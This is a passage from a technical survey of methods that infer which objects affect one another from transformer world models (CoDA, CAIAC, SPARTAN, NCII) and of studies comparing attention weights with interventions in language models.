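A world model is a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current one and, often, an action by a robot or player. If the model is a transformer with one piece of input per object, each layer's attention weights form a table with a number for every pair of objects. Since 2020, researchers have used these tables to infer which objects affect one another at a given moment. Inferring an effect wherever attention exceeds a threshold gave mixed results when compared with known causes, and some later systems replace this method or change the network so that attention can be switched off.

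### Recombining recordings with CoDA

Pitis and colleagues started from the problem that an ordinary causal graph gives little information about a particular event. In a game of billiards, for example, the graph has an arrow from ball A to ball B if changing A's state would change B's next state in at least one situation. Any ball can hit any other, so the graph has nearly every possible arrow, regardless of which balls collide in a given shot.

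A local causal graph applies the same rule to a limited region of states. It has an arrow from A to B if the region contains two states that differ only in A and lead to different next states for B. If the two balls are far apart in every state in the region, the graph has no arrow between them.

The graph therefore depends on the choice of region. Enlarging the region can add arrows but never remove them, because the larger region still contains every pair of states that established an arrow. If the region contains only the actual state, there are no pairs to compare, so there are no arrows. Pitis and colleagues use a small neighbourhood of the actual state. A ball that narrowly misses another may then have no arrow to it, even though its position is an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, because a slightly different position would have led to a collision.

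To infer the graph, they trained a transformer to predict the next state and then examined its attention. One layer's weights are not enough, because after the first layer each object's vector already contains information from other objects. They therefore multiplied the attention tables of successive layers. For two layers, the influence of object j on object i is

M_ij = Σ_k a²_ik a¹_kj

where a¹ and a² are the weights in the first and second layers. Suppose ball 1's second-layer attention is 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on ball 2. In the first layer, ball 1 had 0.9 on itself, 0.1 on ball 2 and almost none on ball 3, while ball 2 had 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on ball 3. Ball 3's influence on ball 1 is then about 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With the threshold of 0.05 that they used for colliding shapes, ball 3 counts as affecting ball 1, although ball 1 never attended to it directly.

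Multiplying attention weights across layers is partly justified. In a simple network without attention, the product of the layers' absolute weights is an upper limit on how fast each output can change with each input. Using attention weights instead gives only an approximation, because they leave out the size of the values they multiply.

CoDA (Counterfactual Data Augmentation) uses the graph to make extra training data. Suppose balls A and B collide in one recording while C rolls freely, and C also rolls freely in a second recording. CoDA replaces C's motion in the first recording with its motion from the second. It then applies the attention test to the new combination and discards it if C is no longer independent of the others. If 1,600 recorded steps each contain four objects moving independently, there are 1,600⁴, or about 6.5 trillion, possible combinations.

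For CoDA, missing an arrow in the graph is worse than adding a false one. A missing arrow may lead CoDA to create an impossible example in which one ball passes through another, while a false arrow only prevents it from recombining two recordings. A low threshold for drawing arrows therefore makes sense, and a graph that works well for CoDA may still contain many arrows that don't represent causes.

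Pitis and colleagues report areas under the ROC curve of 0.96 and 0.91 for a mixture of simple networks on two artificial systems, not for attention on the colliding shapes. On the shapes, attention did well, and better than the mixture.

In a version of Pong with 50,000 recorded steps, adding an equal amount of recombined data raised the success rate from 22.8% to 66.6%. With 250,000 steps, the rate rose from 78.2% to 85.0%. These gains do not show that the graph was accurate, since CoDA can benefit from a graph with many false arrows. In the tasks with colliding shapes, the simulator's true graph always gave better results than attention, by what Pitis and colleagues call a sizable gap. For a simulated robot arm that pushes objects, they did not use attention and instead assumed that the arm could not affect anything more than 10 centimetres away.

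### Measuring what an action can change

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, asked a narrower question, namely which objects a robot's action can affect in the present state. Their system, CAIAC, also recombines recordings, but it replaces attention with a measure called causal action influence, which Maximilian Seitzer, Bernhard Schölkopf and Georg Martius proposed in 2021. For object j in state s, it is

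C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s) = E_a [ D( P(S′_j | s, a) ‖ P(S′_j | s) ) ]

The left-hand expression is the mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′_j, which measures how much knowing the action helps predict that state. On the right, E_a is the average over possible actions, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the robot is too far away to touch a block, the prediction for the block is the same for every action, so the score is 0.

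A network predicts each object's next state as a mean and a variance. CAIAC runs it with 64 random actions and compares each prediction with the mixture of all 64. If the predictions are precise, and half the actions move a block to the same place while the rest leave it where it is, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If only one action in 64 moves the block, the score is about 0.08.

This measure is much closer to a but-for test than attention is. If the environment is deterministic, there are finitely many actions and the score is exact, then the score is above 0 whenever two actions would lead to different next states for the object. In that case, whichever action the robot took, some other action would have led to a different next state, so the robot's action was a but-for cause of the object's exact next state. Contingencies make no difference within a single step, because the action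 does not affect the rest of the present state.

The match is limited to the exact next state. If a block is about to fall off a table whatever the robot does, a nudge may change where it lands and so produce a positive score, even though the nudge doesn't cause the fall. A threshold above 0 also excludes rare possibilities. If one action in 1,000 would move the block, the exact score is about 0.008, and a sample of 64 actions would probably not include that action. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts such a possibility in full, whereas the threshold acts more like the α₁-necessity condition in functional actual cause.

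Armengol Urpí and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for each method and kept the one that made the robot most successful at its task, so the choice of threshold is not a judgement about causation either. For comparison, they used attention in two ways: one considered only the action's influence on each object, and the other, as in CoDA, also considered the objects' influence on one another.

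| Task | Causal action influence | Attention, action only | Attention, full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing two cubes | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lifting one of four cubes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 or 0.3 (the paper gives both) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The threshold for causal action influence is 40 times higher in one cube task than in the other. If an action can only decide between two outcomes, its score cannot exceed 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. With the higher threshold of 2.0, the method would therefore miss an action that completely controlled whether a light was on or off.

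To measure accuracy on the pushing task, Armengol Urpí and colleagues assumed as ground truth that the robot could influence a cube only if its gripper was within 7 centimetres of it. They then varied each method's detection threshold and plotted the share of true influences it found against its share of false alarms. The area under this curve was about 0.9 for causal action influence, with little variation across ten trained networks. Attention had poor accuracy, and its curves varied widely between networks, so a threshold that suited one might not suit another.

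The comparison somewhat favours causal action influence because, like the distance rule, it does not depend on which action the robot takes. Causal action influence averages over actions, whereas attention can change with the action. The distance rule is also only an approximation, since whether the gripper can reach a cube in one step depends on more than distance.

Attention weights were not even a reliable sign that each object's next state depended on its own current state. Armengol Urpí and colleagues plotted the multiplied attention weights over an episode and found that the diagonal, which represents each object's influence on itself, was not consistently high. It should have been, because an untouched cube stays where it is, so its current position is the best predictor of its next one.

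The network's design may explain this. A standard transformer adds each attention layer's output to the existing vector, so an object's own state can reach the next layer without passing through attention. Multiplying the attention weights leaves out this route. If their transformer had such connections, it could have used every object's past correctly even though its attention table did not show it. The predictions could then be sound, and the mistake would be treating attention as a complete record of what the network used.

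They also tested the recombined examples directly by setting a kitchen simulator to the start of each example, replaying the recorded actions 50 times, and checking whether the final state matched the example's. Most of CAIAC's examples matched, while most of those based on attention did not. This is stronger evidence than the distance rule provides, because it tests the claimed independence by making the change. When the robot started with other kitchen objects in unfamiliar positions, it moved the kettle in 81% of trials with CAIAC and at most 18% with attention. For opening the microwave, the figures were 75% and at most 7%.

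CAIAC owes part of this advantage to its assumption that objects rarely affect one another except through the robot, so it never has to detect one cube hitting another. It also needs realistic predictions for actions the robot did not take. The kitchen recordings came from skilled demonstrations with little random movement, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added recordings of random actions, which they also gave to the attention-based methods.

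### Attention that can be switched off

Ordinary attention always gives every object some weight, so a network can predict well while spreading attention over objects that don't matter. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, changed the network to remove this freedom. Their model places a gate between each pair of objects in every layer. The gate from object j to object i is either open (1) or closed (0), and the network draws its value at random:

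A_ij = 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j)

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key from ordinary attention, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A score of 3 opens the gate about 95% of the time, and a score of −3 about 5% of the time. A closed gate leaves object j's value out of the sum that updates object i. Researchers call this hard attention. A yes-or-no choice has no gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

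With several layers, information can travel through an intermediate object. SPARTAN keeps track of this with a path matrix:

Ā = (A^L + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

A^l contains the gates in layer l, L is the number of layers, and I is the identity matrix. The entry Ā_ij is the number of routes from object j to object i. Suppose only the gate from object 3 to object 2 is open in the first layer, and only the gate from object 2 to object 1 is open in the second. There is then one route from object 3 to object 1, although no single gate connects them. If the two layers were swapped, there would be no such route, because object 2 would pass on its information before receiving any from object 3.

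The identity matrix represents the connections that carry each object's vector forward without attention, so every object always has a route from its own past. This avoids the problem in CAIAC's comparison, but the dependence is built into SPARTAN rather than learned.

Gates alone would not make the graph sparse, since the network could leave them all open. Training therefore minimises the average number of routes on condition that the prediction error stays at or below a target τ, the error of a model with every connection open:

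minimise E[|Ā|] subject to E[error] ≤ τ

The network minimises |Ā| + λ(error − τ), and λ grows whenever the error is above the target τ. λ starts high, so the network first learns to predict and only later closes gates. A fixed penalty worked badly because it closed every gate when it was too strong.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on two simulated environments and on real traffic data. Interventional Pong has two paddles, a ball and a score, and some episodes have altered physics, such as added gravity. CREATE is a physics simulation with balls, a wall, a ladder and a cannon. In both, the network received images and an outline of each object, which the researchers supplied. The traffic data came from Waymo, a maker of driverless cars, and the model had to predict one car's movement from about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines.

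The table gives the average number of errors, counting each arrow that was missing from the learned graph or wrongly included in it.

| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer with thresholded attention | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph for all states | 5.42 | 8.77 | not tested |

SPARTAN made far fewer errors and predicted about as accurately as the ordinary transformer. Its prediction error was slightly lower in Pong (8.60 against 8.83) and CREATE (246.6 against 265.5), and slightly higher in traffic (0.52 against 0.51).

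The ordinary transformer's graph errors are surprisingly high, given that Lei and colleagues used the true graphs to choose the threshold that gave it the fewest. A high enough threshold removes every arrow, so the transformer should do no worse than an empty graph. Its errors make sense if they include missing arrows from each object to itself. In Pong, an empty graph would miss four of these self-arrows, plus the ball's constant effect on both paddles. In CREATE, it would miss six, plus an occasional collision. These totals are close to the transformer's 6.37 and 6.29 errors. SPARTAN gets self-arrows right automatically because of the identity matrix, so much of its advantage in the simulations could come from them and not from detecting interactions better.

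This problem affects the traffic result less, because the graph concerns which vehicles affect one car. But the graph is checked against people's judgements about which vehicles mattered, which Lei and colleagues describe as subjective. The traffic data also show why distance rules like CAIAC's do not work everywhere, since a vehicle far ahead in the same lane can matter more than a nearby one going the other way.

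A second test measured how much the prediction error changed when objects that, according to the true graph, did not affect the predicted object were removed. In traffic, the error changed by 33% for the ordinary transformer. Earlier work had reduced this to 22% by training on altered scenes, and SPARTAN's change was smaller still. In CREATE, SPARTAN again had the smallest change, compared with 74% for the fixed graph and 138% for the ordinary transformer. In Pong, the fixed graph was also robust, with a change of 22%, because the true graph is nearly the same at every step.

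Counting wrong arrows tests whether the learned graph matches the world. To test what the network's predictions depend on, the researchers removed objects, but only ones that should not matter. This can reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant object, but it does not check whether removing an object with an arrow would change the prediction.

### What a path does and does not establish

If there is no path from object j to object i, j's value cannot affect the prediction for i while the gates stay as they are. Thresholded attention gives no such guarantee, because weights below the threshold still let information through. The gates guarantee this only if they apply to both the numerator of the attention fraction and the denominator, which sums the scores to normalise them. The formula that Lei and colleagues print applies the gates only to the numerator. As written, it would let an object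 behind a closed gate slightly affect the output by changing that sum.

Even then, as in Random Vectors, a closed gate doesn't rule out object j as an actual cause, because object j's key helps determine whether the gate opens. If the ball had been closer to the paddle, the gate might have opened and changed the prediction.

An open path is weaker evidence because it shows only that information could have passed. Later layers may have ignored that information or cancelled it out. The penalty on each open path makes useless paths less likely. Training favours a path only if it lowers the prediction error by more than roughly 1/λ, so the graph shows which objects improve prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

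An object can help a network predict another object's behavior without causing that behavior. Suppose two cars brake for the same red light, and the network's input includes vehicles and lane markings but not traffic lights. One car's braking is good evidence that the other will brake, so a path between them lowers the prediction error. The path correctly shows that the network's forecast for the second car depends on the first, even though the first car did not make the second one stop.

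The penalty also causes a problem in cases of overdetermination, as when either of two side-by-side obstacles would stop a block. The network can predict the block's position from one obstacle alone, and keeping paths from both increases the penalty without improving the prediction. Training therefore favours a graph with only one path, even though under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition only the pair together is a cause. An ordinary transformer might attend to both obstacles, so here the penalty can make the graph less complete.

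None of these experiments tests preemption. In the simulations, the network predicts one short step at a time. If one ball hits a target just before another would have, the graph for that step may include only the first ball, which matches the usual verdict on Suzy and Billy. But the second ball is left out because it is still too far away to affect the target in that step. The network does not compute what would have happened if the first ball had missed. The traffic model forecasts nine seconds ahead, which is long enough for preemption to occur. A car might stop behind a van when it would otherwise have stopped behind a lorry further on, and the graph cannot represent the lorry as a backup cause.

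The language around these models has become more cautious. The 2024 title described SPARTAN as "Learning Local Causation", while the later conference version of *SPARTAN* is subtitled "A Sparse Transformer World Model Attending to What Matters". Its abstract says the model learns context-dependent interaction structures, but still refers to local causal graphs when reporting the results.

Work on choosing actions changed in a similar way. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced STICA, a system that gives each object a "causality score" between 0 and 1 and uses it to scale attention. STICA uses fixed rules for which groups of objects can affect others, and its network learns only how likely each object is to belong to the causal group. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reuses this mechanism and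 its name, but cautions that the scores are learned measures of relevance, not independently identified causal effects.

### Using sparse graphs to recover physical quantities

Lei and colleagues did not prove that their training method finds the right graph. Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) later proved a related result in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*. It concerns when a network given observations of moving objects must represent hidden quantities, such as an object's mass or a spring's strength, separately instead of mixing them.

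Suppose one hidden quantity affects only the first object and another affects only the second. A network could instead represent half their sum and half their difference and keep the same information. Each object would then depend on both numbers, so the graph would need four arrows instead of two. A penalty on the number of arrows therefore favours representing the two quantities separately.

The theorem gives a condition for this to work. For each quantity i, take everything it affects, and find the quantities that affect all of those things. The only one must be i itself:

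∩_{a ∈ Ch(i)} Pa(a) = {i}

Ch(i) is the set of things that i affects, and Pa(a) is the set of quantities that affect a. The condition is easier to meet with local graphs, because one can combine evidence from different moments. In a collision between balls 1 and 2, both masses affect both balls, so that collision cannot separate the two masses. Likewise, a collision between balls 1 and 3 cannot separate their masses. But only the mass of ball 1 is involved in both collisions, so together they identify it.

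The proof assumes that the network reproduces the motion exactly and uses no more arrows than the true system. Baumgartner and colleagues could not enforce either condition directly, so they trained SPARTAN with its usual penalty and tested it on four simulated systems. They measured how closely each learned number matched one true quantity, with 1 as a perfect score. On the two systems where a fixed graph was enough in theory, both SPARTAN and a fixed-graph model scored close to 1. On the two that required local graphs, only SPARTAN scored highly.

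An ordinary transformer also scored highly in one of the latter systems, in which five balls bounced off one another. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that softmax attention favours sparse connections enough for simple cases, as Pitis and colleagues had found. Only SPARTAN did well in all four systems, and it needed an extra penalty on large attention scores. Without this penalty, the gates could become so firmly set as the network learned to predict that training could no longer change them.

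The theorem concerns quantities that stay the same throughout a recording, and it defines an arrow by whether a derivative is non-zero. It can therefore support the claim that a network has learned the mass of a ball, but it does not establish which ball caused the outcome of a particular collision when another ball would have had the same effect.

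## Testing a cause by removing the object

Lei and colleagues removed objects to check a graph that their network had already learned. Chuck and colleagues' 2025 method, Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII), instead uses removal to decide whether one object affects another. It counts an effect if the second object would have behaved differently without the first. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, any alternative value of a variable can show that it is a cause, but NCII tries only absence. For an obstacle with 1,001 possible positions, it makes one comparison instead of up to 1,000.

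Each object i has a state, such as its position and speed, and a null state, which means that it is not present. Let s be the state of the whole scene, s ∘ sᵢ the same scene with object i absent, and s′ⱼ what object j actually did next. Object i interacts with object j if

p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s ∘ sᵢ)

If the environment is deterministic and absence counts as a possible value, removing an object is a but-for test with a single alternative. Any object whose removal changes j's exact next state is then an actual cause of that state under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. An object that fails the test may still be a cause, because putting it in a different position might have changed the state, or because the state changes only when two objects are removed together.

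### Comparing two predictions

Nobody can replay a collision with one ball missing, so NCII trains a network, f, to predict the result. The network receives the state, the robot's action and a mask that hides some objects. It learns from recorded episodes that contain different sets of objects, and outputs a probability distribution for each object's next state. To test object i, NCII runs f on the same moment with i shown and with i hidden, and compares the probabilities of what actually happened. The printed rule is

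log( f_shown(s′ⱼ) − f_hidden(s′ⱼ) ) > ε

This must be a misprint, although Chuck and colleagues kept it in the conference version. The logarithm is undefined whenever hiding the object leaves the probability unchanged or raises it. The result also depends on the scale of the probability densities, which can exceed 1 for continuous quantities. With ε = 1, densities of 100 and 90 would pass, because log 10 is about 2.3, even though hiding the object hardly matters. Densities of 0.6 and 0.1 would fail, because log 0.5 is about −0.7, even though the outcome is six times as likely with the object there. The accompanying text describes a difference between log-likelihoods:

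log f_shown(s′ⱼ) − log f_hidden(s′ⱼ) > ε

This version gives about 0.1 for the first pair and 1.8 for the second. Chuck and colleagues set ε to 1, which requires the outcome to be at least 2.7 times as likely with the object as without it, so only the second pair passes.

Suppose a red ball moving at 2 metres per second hits a stationary blue ball of the same mass head-on. The red ball stops and the blue ball moves off at 2 metres per second. Let f predict the blue ball's speed as a normal distribution with the correct mean and a standard deviation σ of 0.5. The mean is 2 with the red ball shown and 0 with it hidden. The difference in log-likelihood is the squared gap between the means divided by 2σ², or 4/0.5 = 8, so NCII detects an interaction. The red ball is also a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, since the blue ball would have stayed still without it. If the red ball had missed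 the blue one, both predictions would have a mean of 0, and NCII would detect no interaction.

By the same formula, a touch that changed the blue ball's speed by less than about 0.7 metres per second would not count as a cause. The smallest detectable effect therefore depends on how precise the network's predictions are. NCII keeps the variance at or above 0.001, so the smallest shift it can detect in a single quantity is about 0.045 on its normalised scale.

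A network may predict badly when it has rarely seen a particular combination of objects. It may then give the actual outcome a low probability for that reason alone, which looks like an interaction. To reduce such errors, Chuck and colleagues train a second network, h, to predict the test's answers from the state and action. They then alternate between two steps:

- Train f with masks from h, so that it practises predicting without the objects that h marks as irrelevant.
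- Run the removal test with the new f, and train h on the results.

The printed objective for h lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would train h to give the wrong answers. Once trained, h gives all the answers in one pass, whereas the test needs a separate comparison for every pair of objects. The alternation can also reinforce a mistake, because if h marks a relevant object as irrelevant, f learns to predict those moments without it, and the next test may again find the object irrelevant.

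### When the data contain no absences

In this version of Random Vectors, each episode includes a random subset of the variables, so f learns from real absences. The other environments (colliding shapes, air hockey, a robot arm pushing a block and a robot arm in a kitchen) don't vary the set of objects in this way, so Chuck and colleagues simulated absences. They trained another network to predict an object's next state from its current state alone. Where that prediction was accurate, they assumed that nothing else had affected the object, and randomly marked other objects as absent.

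This works for a rolling ball, which would keep rolling if the distant balls disappeared. It doesn't work for steady influences, such as a shelf holding up a block. The block stays where it is, so its current state perfectly predicts its next one. The procedure may then mark the shelf as absent, and f learns that the block would stay in mid-air without it. When NCII simulates absences, it detects whether one object disturbed another's usual course. This is a narrower test than whether removing the object would make a difference.

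Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, used a similar assumption for driving. They trained a network to predict from a car's video whether the driver would go or stop. When the driver had stopped, they hid each vehicle or pedestrian in turn and chose as the cause the one whose removal gave the highest score for "go". During training, they also hid random objects in scenes where the driver kept going, assuming that the driver would have kept going without them. Hiding objects during training raised the average accuracy of locating the labelled cause from 34.4% to 43.0% for crossing vehicles and from 24.7% to 39.8% for parked ones, but only from 79.7% to 81.0% in congestion.

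The removal also has to be complete. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes an edit that erased a vehicle from a video but left the red glare of its tail lights. A network could still infer that the vehicle was there, so the researchers excluded such cases. *VOID* (2026) introduced a video model that removes an object and its physical effects on the rest of the scene. In 125 comparisons between seven models, viewers chose its result 64.8% of the time. But real videos have no recorded counterfactual to compare with, so the viewers' choices measure how plausible the results look.

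Removing an object can also cause new events. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) discusses cases in which one object blocks the path between two others. If we remove the blocker, the other two collide, which does not happen in the recording. The model therefore has to simulate what the remaining objects would do, rather than only delete the blocker's recorded effects. NCII mostly avoids this difficulty by predicting one step at a time.

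### Error rates

Chuck and colleagues compared two versions of NCII with JACI, the gradient test, attention and Neural Contextual Decomposition (NCD), which looks for states where an outcome does not depend on a variable. One version of NCII uses PointNet, a network design for unordered sets of objects, and the other uses a graph network. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. The last column repeats the lowest of the earlier error rates for JACI, the gradient test and attention.

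| Task | NCII, PointNet | NCII, graph | NCD | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 0.8 | 1.0 | 30.3 | 1.6 (JACI) |
| Two candidates | 1.4 | 1.4 | 22.1 | 2.0 (JACI) |
| Six candidates | 25.1 | 26.3 | 31.1 | 27.3 (JACI) |
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5 | 6.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 (gradient) |
| Six colliding shapes | 7.4 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 18.4 (attention) |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 16.9 (JACI) |
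| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 7.2 | 49.5 | 6.2 (JACI) |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 7.2 | 10.0 | 39.2 | 19.7 (JACI) |

The PointNet version has the lowest error on every task. Its advantage is large for the colliding shapes and the kitchen, but on the task with six candidates its 2-point lead over JACI is too small to mean much, given standard errors of about 5 points. The outcome in that task is an average over the candidates, so each candidate has a smaller effect, which may be why all the methods do poorly on it.

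Removal also fits the benchmark's definition of a cause better than random replacement does. In the earlier one-number example, the candidate a affected the outcome Y only when its gate was open, and otherwise Y equalled p. Suppose Y also equals p when a is absent. When the gate is closed and p = −0.8, removing a leaves Y at −0.8. When the gate is open, with a = 0.5 and p = 0.2, removing a changes Y from 0.35 to 0.2. Both results match the benchmark. A random replacement could open the closed gate, which removal cannot do.

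The choice of threshold, ε, matters more than Chuck and colleagues suggest when they call it "quite robust". With one candidate, the error stayed between 1.1% and 4.4% as ε went from 0.1 to 3.5. On a simple colliding-shapes task, the error rose from 2.8% at ε = 0.5 to 6.4% at 1, 21.6% at 1.5 and 43.5% at 3.5. They propose choosing ε without known answers by grouping the log-likelihood differences into two clusters and taking a point between them.

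A transformer version of NCII did worse, with errors of 2.6%, 4.9% and 41.3% for one, two and six candidates. Chuck and colleagues hid objects by setting their attention to zero, but found that blocking attention in one layer did not stop information from passing between objects in later layers.

### Choosing what a robot learns from

NCII is meant to help robots learn from failure. In a technique called hindsight relabelling, a robot that fails to push a block to its goal treats the place where the block ended up as if it were the goal. If the robot never touched the block, this rewards it for doing nothing. In air hockey, where the puck slides down towards the robot, relabelling can reward the robot for missing it.

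Hindsight Relabeling using Interactions (HInt) keeps an attempt only if a chain of interactions connects the robot's actions to the target object. For example, an action may move the gripper, which pushes the block two steps later. In environments with extra obstacles, Chuck and colleagues used a simpler rule that checks only whether the part the robot controls interacted with the target.

HInt reportedly learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods, measured by how much experience the robot needed. Computing time did not fall by the same factor, because HInt with learned interactions took 1.4 to 2.7 times as long as ordinary hindsight relabelling for the same number of training steps.

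Interactions inferred by NCII worked as well as the simulator's records of contact, and sometimes better. Chuck and colleagues suggest that NCII may ignore contacts that barely move the target. The gain in learning is therefore weak evidence that NCII identifies causes correctly. A filter only has to discard unhelpful attempts to be useful. HInt's chains resemble Lewis's 1973 account of causation and share its weakness, which is that each link may make a difference to the next even though the robot's action made no difference to where the block ended up.

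### Two obstacles

Suppose the block from the earlier example slides along a groove into two side-by-side obstacles, either of which would stop it. Let O1 and O2 be 1 if the obstacles are present, and let S be 1 if the block stops, so S = O1 ∨ O2. All three are 1. When NCII hides the first obstacle, the second still stops the block. The predictions with and without the first obstacle are the same, so the difference in log-likelihood is 0. Hiding only the second gives the same result, so under NCII, neither obstacle counts as having affected the block.

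A Halpern-Pearl check also rejects each obstacle by itself, but then tests the pair. It returns {O1 = 1, O2 = 1} as the cause, as it does for any OR whose inputs are both 1. In a case of this form, the exact search by Woydt and colleagues returns only the joint cause, and each part receives a responsibility of 1/2.

The groove matters because NCII compares exact next states. A block free to turn might rotate if one obstacle were missing, and NCII could then detect each obstacle's effect on the block's motion. The physical benchmarks count contacts, and the block in the groove touches both obstacles, so NCII's two negative answers would also be errors by that standard.

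Li and colleagues describe a similar case from real traffic, in which a driver stops behind another car at a red light. Removing the car would not necessarily make the driver go. Their method always selects the object whose removal gives the highest "go" score, so it would select one even if no removal changed the prediction.

In an appendix, Chuck and colleagues extend their definition to groups of objects. They require that removing the group changes the outcome, that the group is still enough for the outcome when any other objects are absent, and that no smaller group meets both conditions. This makes the two obstacles a joint cause. But it also makes two people a joint cause of lifting a piano that neither could lift alone, whereas the Halpern-Pearl definition counts each person as a cause.

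| Case | NCII | Group definition | Modified Halpern-Pearl definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two obstacles, either enough | neither | the pair | the pair |
| Two lifters, both needed | each one | the pair | each one |

Testing groups also requires much of the search that NCII avoids. A scene with 50 vehicles has 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ groups of any size. *CausalAgents* (2022), a benchmark for traffic forecasting, simultaneously removes all the vehicles that people labelled as relevant. This can reveal a joint effect, but it depends on the labels and does not separate the vehicles' contributions.

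### Presence and position

NCII avoids the problem of the distant obstacle because the only alternative it considers is the object's absence, not the unlikely position in which the obstacle would have blocked the way. But removing an object can miss effects that depend on its position rather than its presence. Suppose an attendant raises the barrier at a car park and a car drives out. The car would also have driven out if the barrier had not existed, so the removal test finds no effect. Yet the barrier's raised position was a but-for cause, since the car would have stopped if the barrier had been down.

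The distant obstacle and the raised barrier have the same structure, since each is out of the way and would have prevented the outcome in another position. Most people would ignore the obstacle but mention the barrier, because the attendant had just raised it and it would normally have been down. Unlike always removing the object, ranking the alternatives by how normal they are can distinguish the two cases.

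Removing an object can create a far-fetched scenario. Without the floor, no block would stay where it is, so the floor is a cause of every block's position under an exact removal test. For some variables, absence has no clear meaning. A lamp without its switch could be permanently on or permanently off, depending on how we connect the wires.

When people judge causes, they also consider how the outcome occurred. MIT CSAIL's *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgment* describes a model in which people's judgements about physical scenes depend on a candidate cause's effect on both whether the outcome occurred and how it occurred. The model uses a different counterfactual comparison for each.

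Researchers can also simulate changes other than removal. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) introduced a benchmark for video models with 2,832 altered scenes, each with one object deleted, moved, resized or given a different mass. The researchers simulated each altered scene separately to find out what would happen. Deleting a heavy ball shows only that the ball mattered, not whether its weight did. To test the effect of weight, researchers can change the ball's mass, which leaves the first frame identical but can alter the motion that follows.

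## Attention weights compared with interventions in trained transformers

The experiments on robots and traffic were mostly about what caused an event that a network models. With a language model, people more often want to know which words or components caused the network's own output. Researchers can test for these causes by intervening on the network, then check whether the attention weights, which the network computes anyway, identify the same ones.

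### The dispute over attention as explanation

Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that early studies found attention heads that linked verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake", or pronouns to the people they referred to. These patterns looked so sensible that many researchers treated a high attention weight as an explanation of the output.

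In their 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the use of attention weights to explain a model's predictions. They showed that very different attention weights could lead a trained model to the same prediction. They also found that attention correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients.

Their experiment tested whether other weights could have produced the same output. Often they could, but this doesn't make the observed weights a wrong account of the run in which they occurred. For example, the three inputs to the earlier attention head had values of 0, 4 and 1. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gave an output of about 1.07. Weights of almost 0, 0.023 and 0.977 give the same output, but the inputs then play different roles. Deleting the third input barely changes the output under the original weights but raises it to almost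 4 under the new ones.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year, asking, as Kadem and Zheng present it, what an explanation has to do. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If a network that rates film reviews attends to emotional words, that is a plausible explanation of its rating even if those words had no effect. On this account, attention can be useful to a reader without being faithful, and only an intervention can show that it is faithful.

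A third paper from 2019, by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, tested the effects of removing attention. Later summaries differ in emphasis. Kadem and Zheng write that removing highly attended words often changed little, while removing others sometimes did great damage. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, write that attention helped predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but gradients predicted it better. On either reading, attention had some value for predicting the effects of an intervention but was unreliable.

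Defining faithfulness by the effects of removing components makes the but-for test the standard. Kadem and Zheng point out that this standard works only if components act independently. If two components do the same job, an explanation can pass the test while omitting both.

### Attending to a word in order to suppress it

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a head's attention to a word makes an answer more or less likely. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found heads of both kinds attending to the same word. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model normally completes the sentence with "Apple", but after the false statement, it gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases.

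Ortu and colleagues measured each head's contribution by calculating how much its output added directly to the score for "Google" compared with the score for "Apple". A few heads strongly favoured "Google", and two in the last two layers strongly favoured "Apple". All of these heads attended mainly to the word "Google". The heads that favoured "Apple", the true answer, did so mostly by lowering the score for "Google" rather than raising the score for "Apple". Someone looking only at the attention weights would have concluded that all these heads did the same thing.

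Ablating the two opposing heads together reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When this changed the answer from "Apple" to "Google", the pair of heads was, or contained, an actual cause of the true answer. In most prompts, though, the model answered "Google" despite these heads, so they did not produce that answer even though they attended to the word.

Ortu and colleagues also strengthened the two heads by multiplying their attention on the false word by five. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%, although they changed only two of the 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%. They tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the one that worked best.

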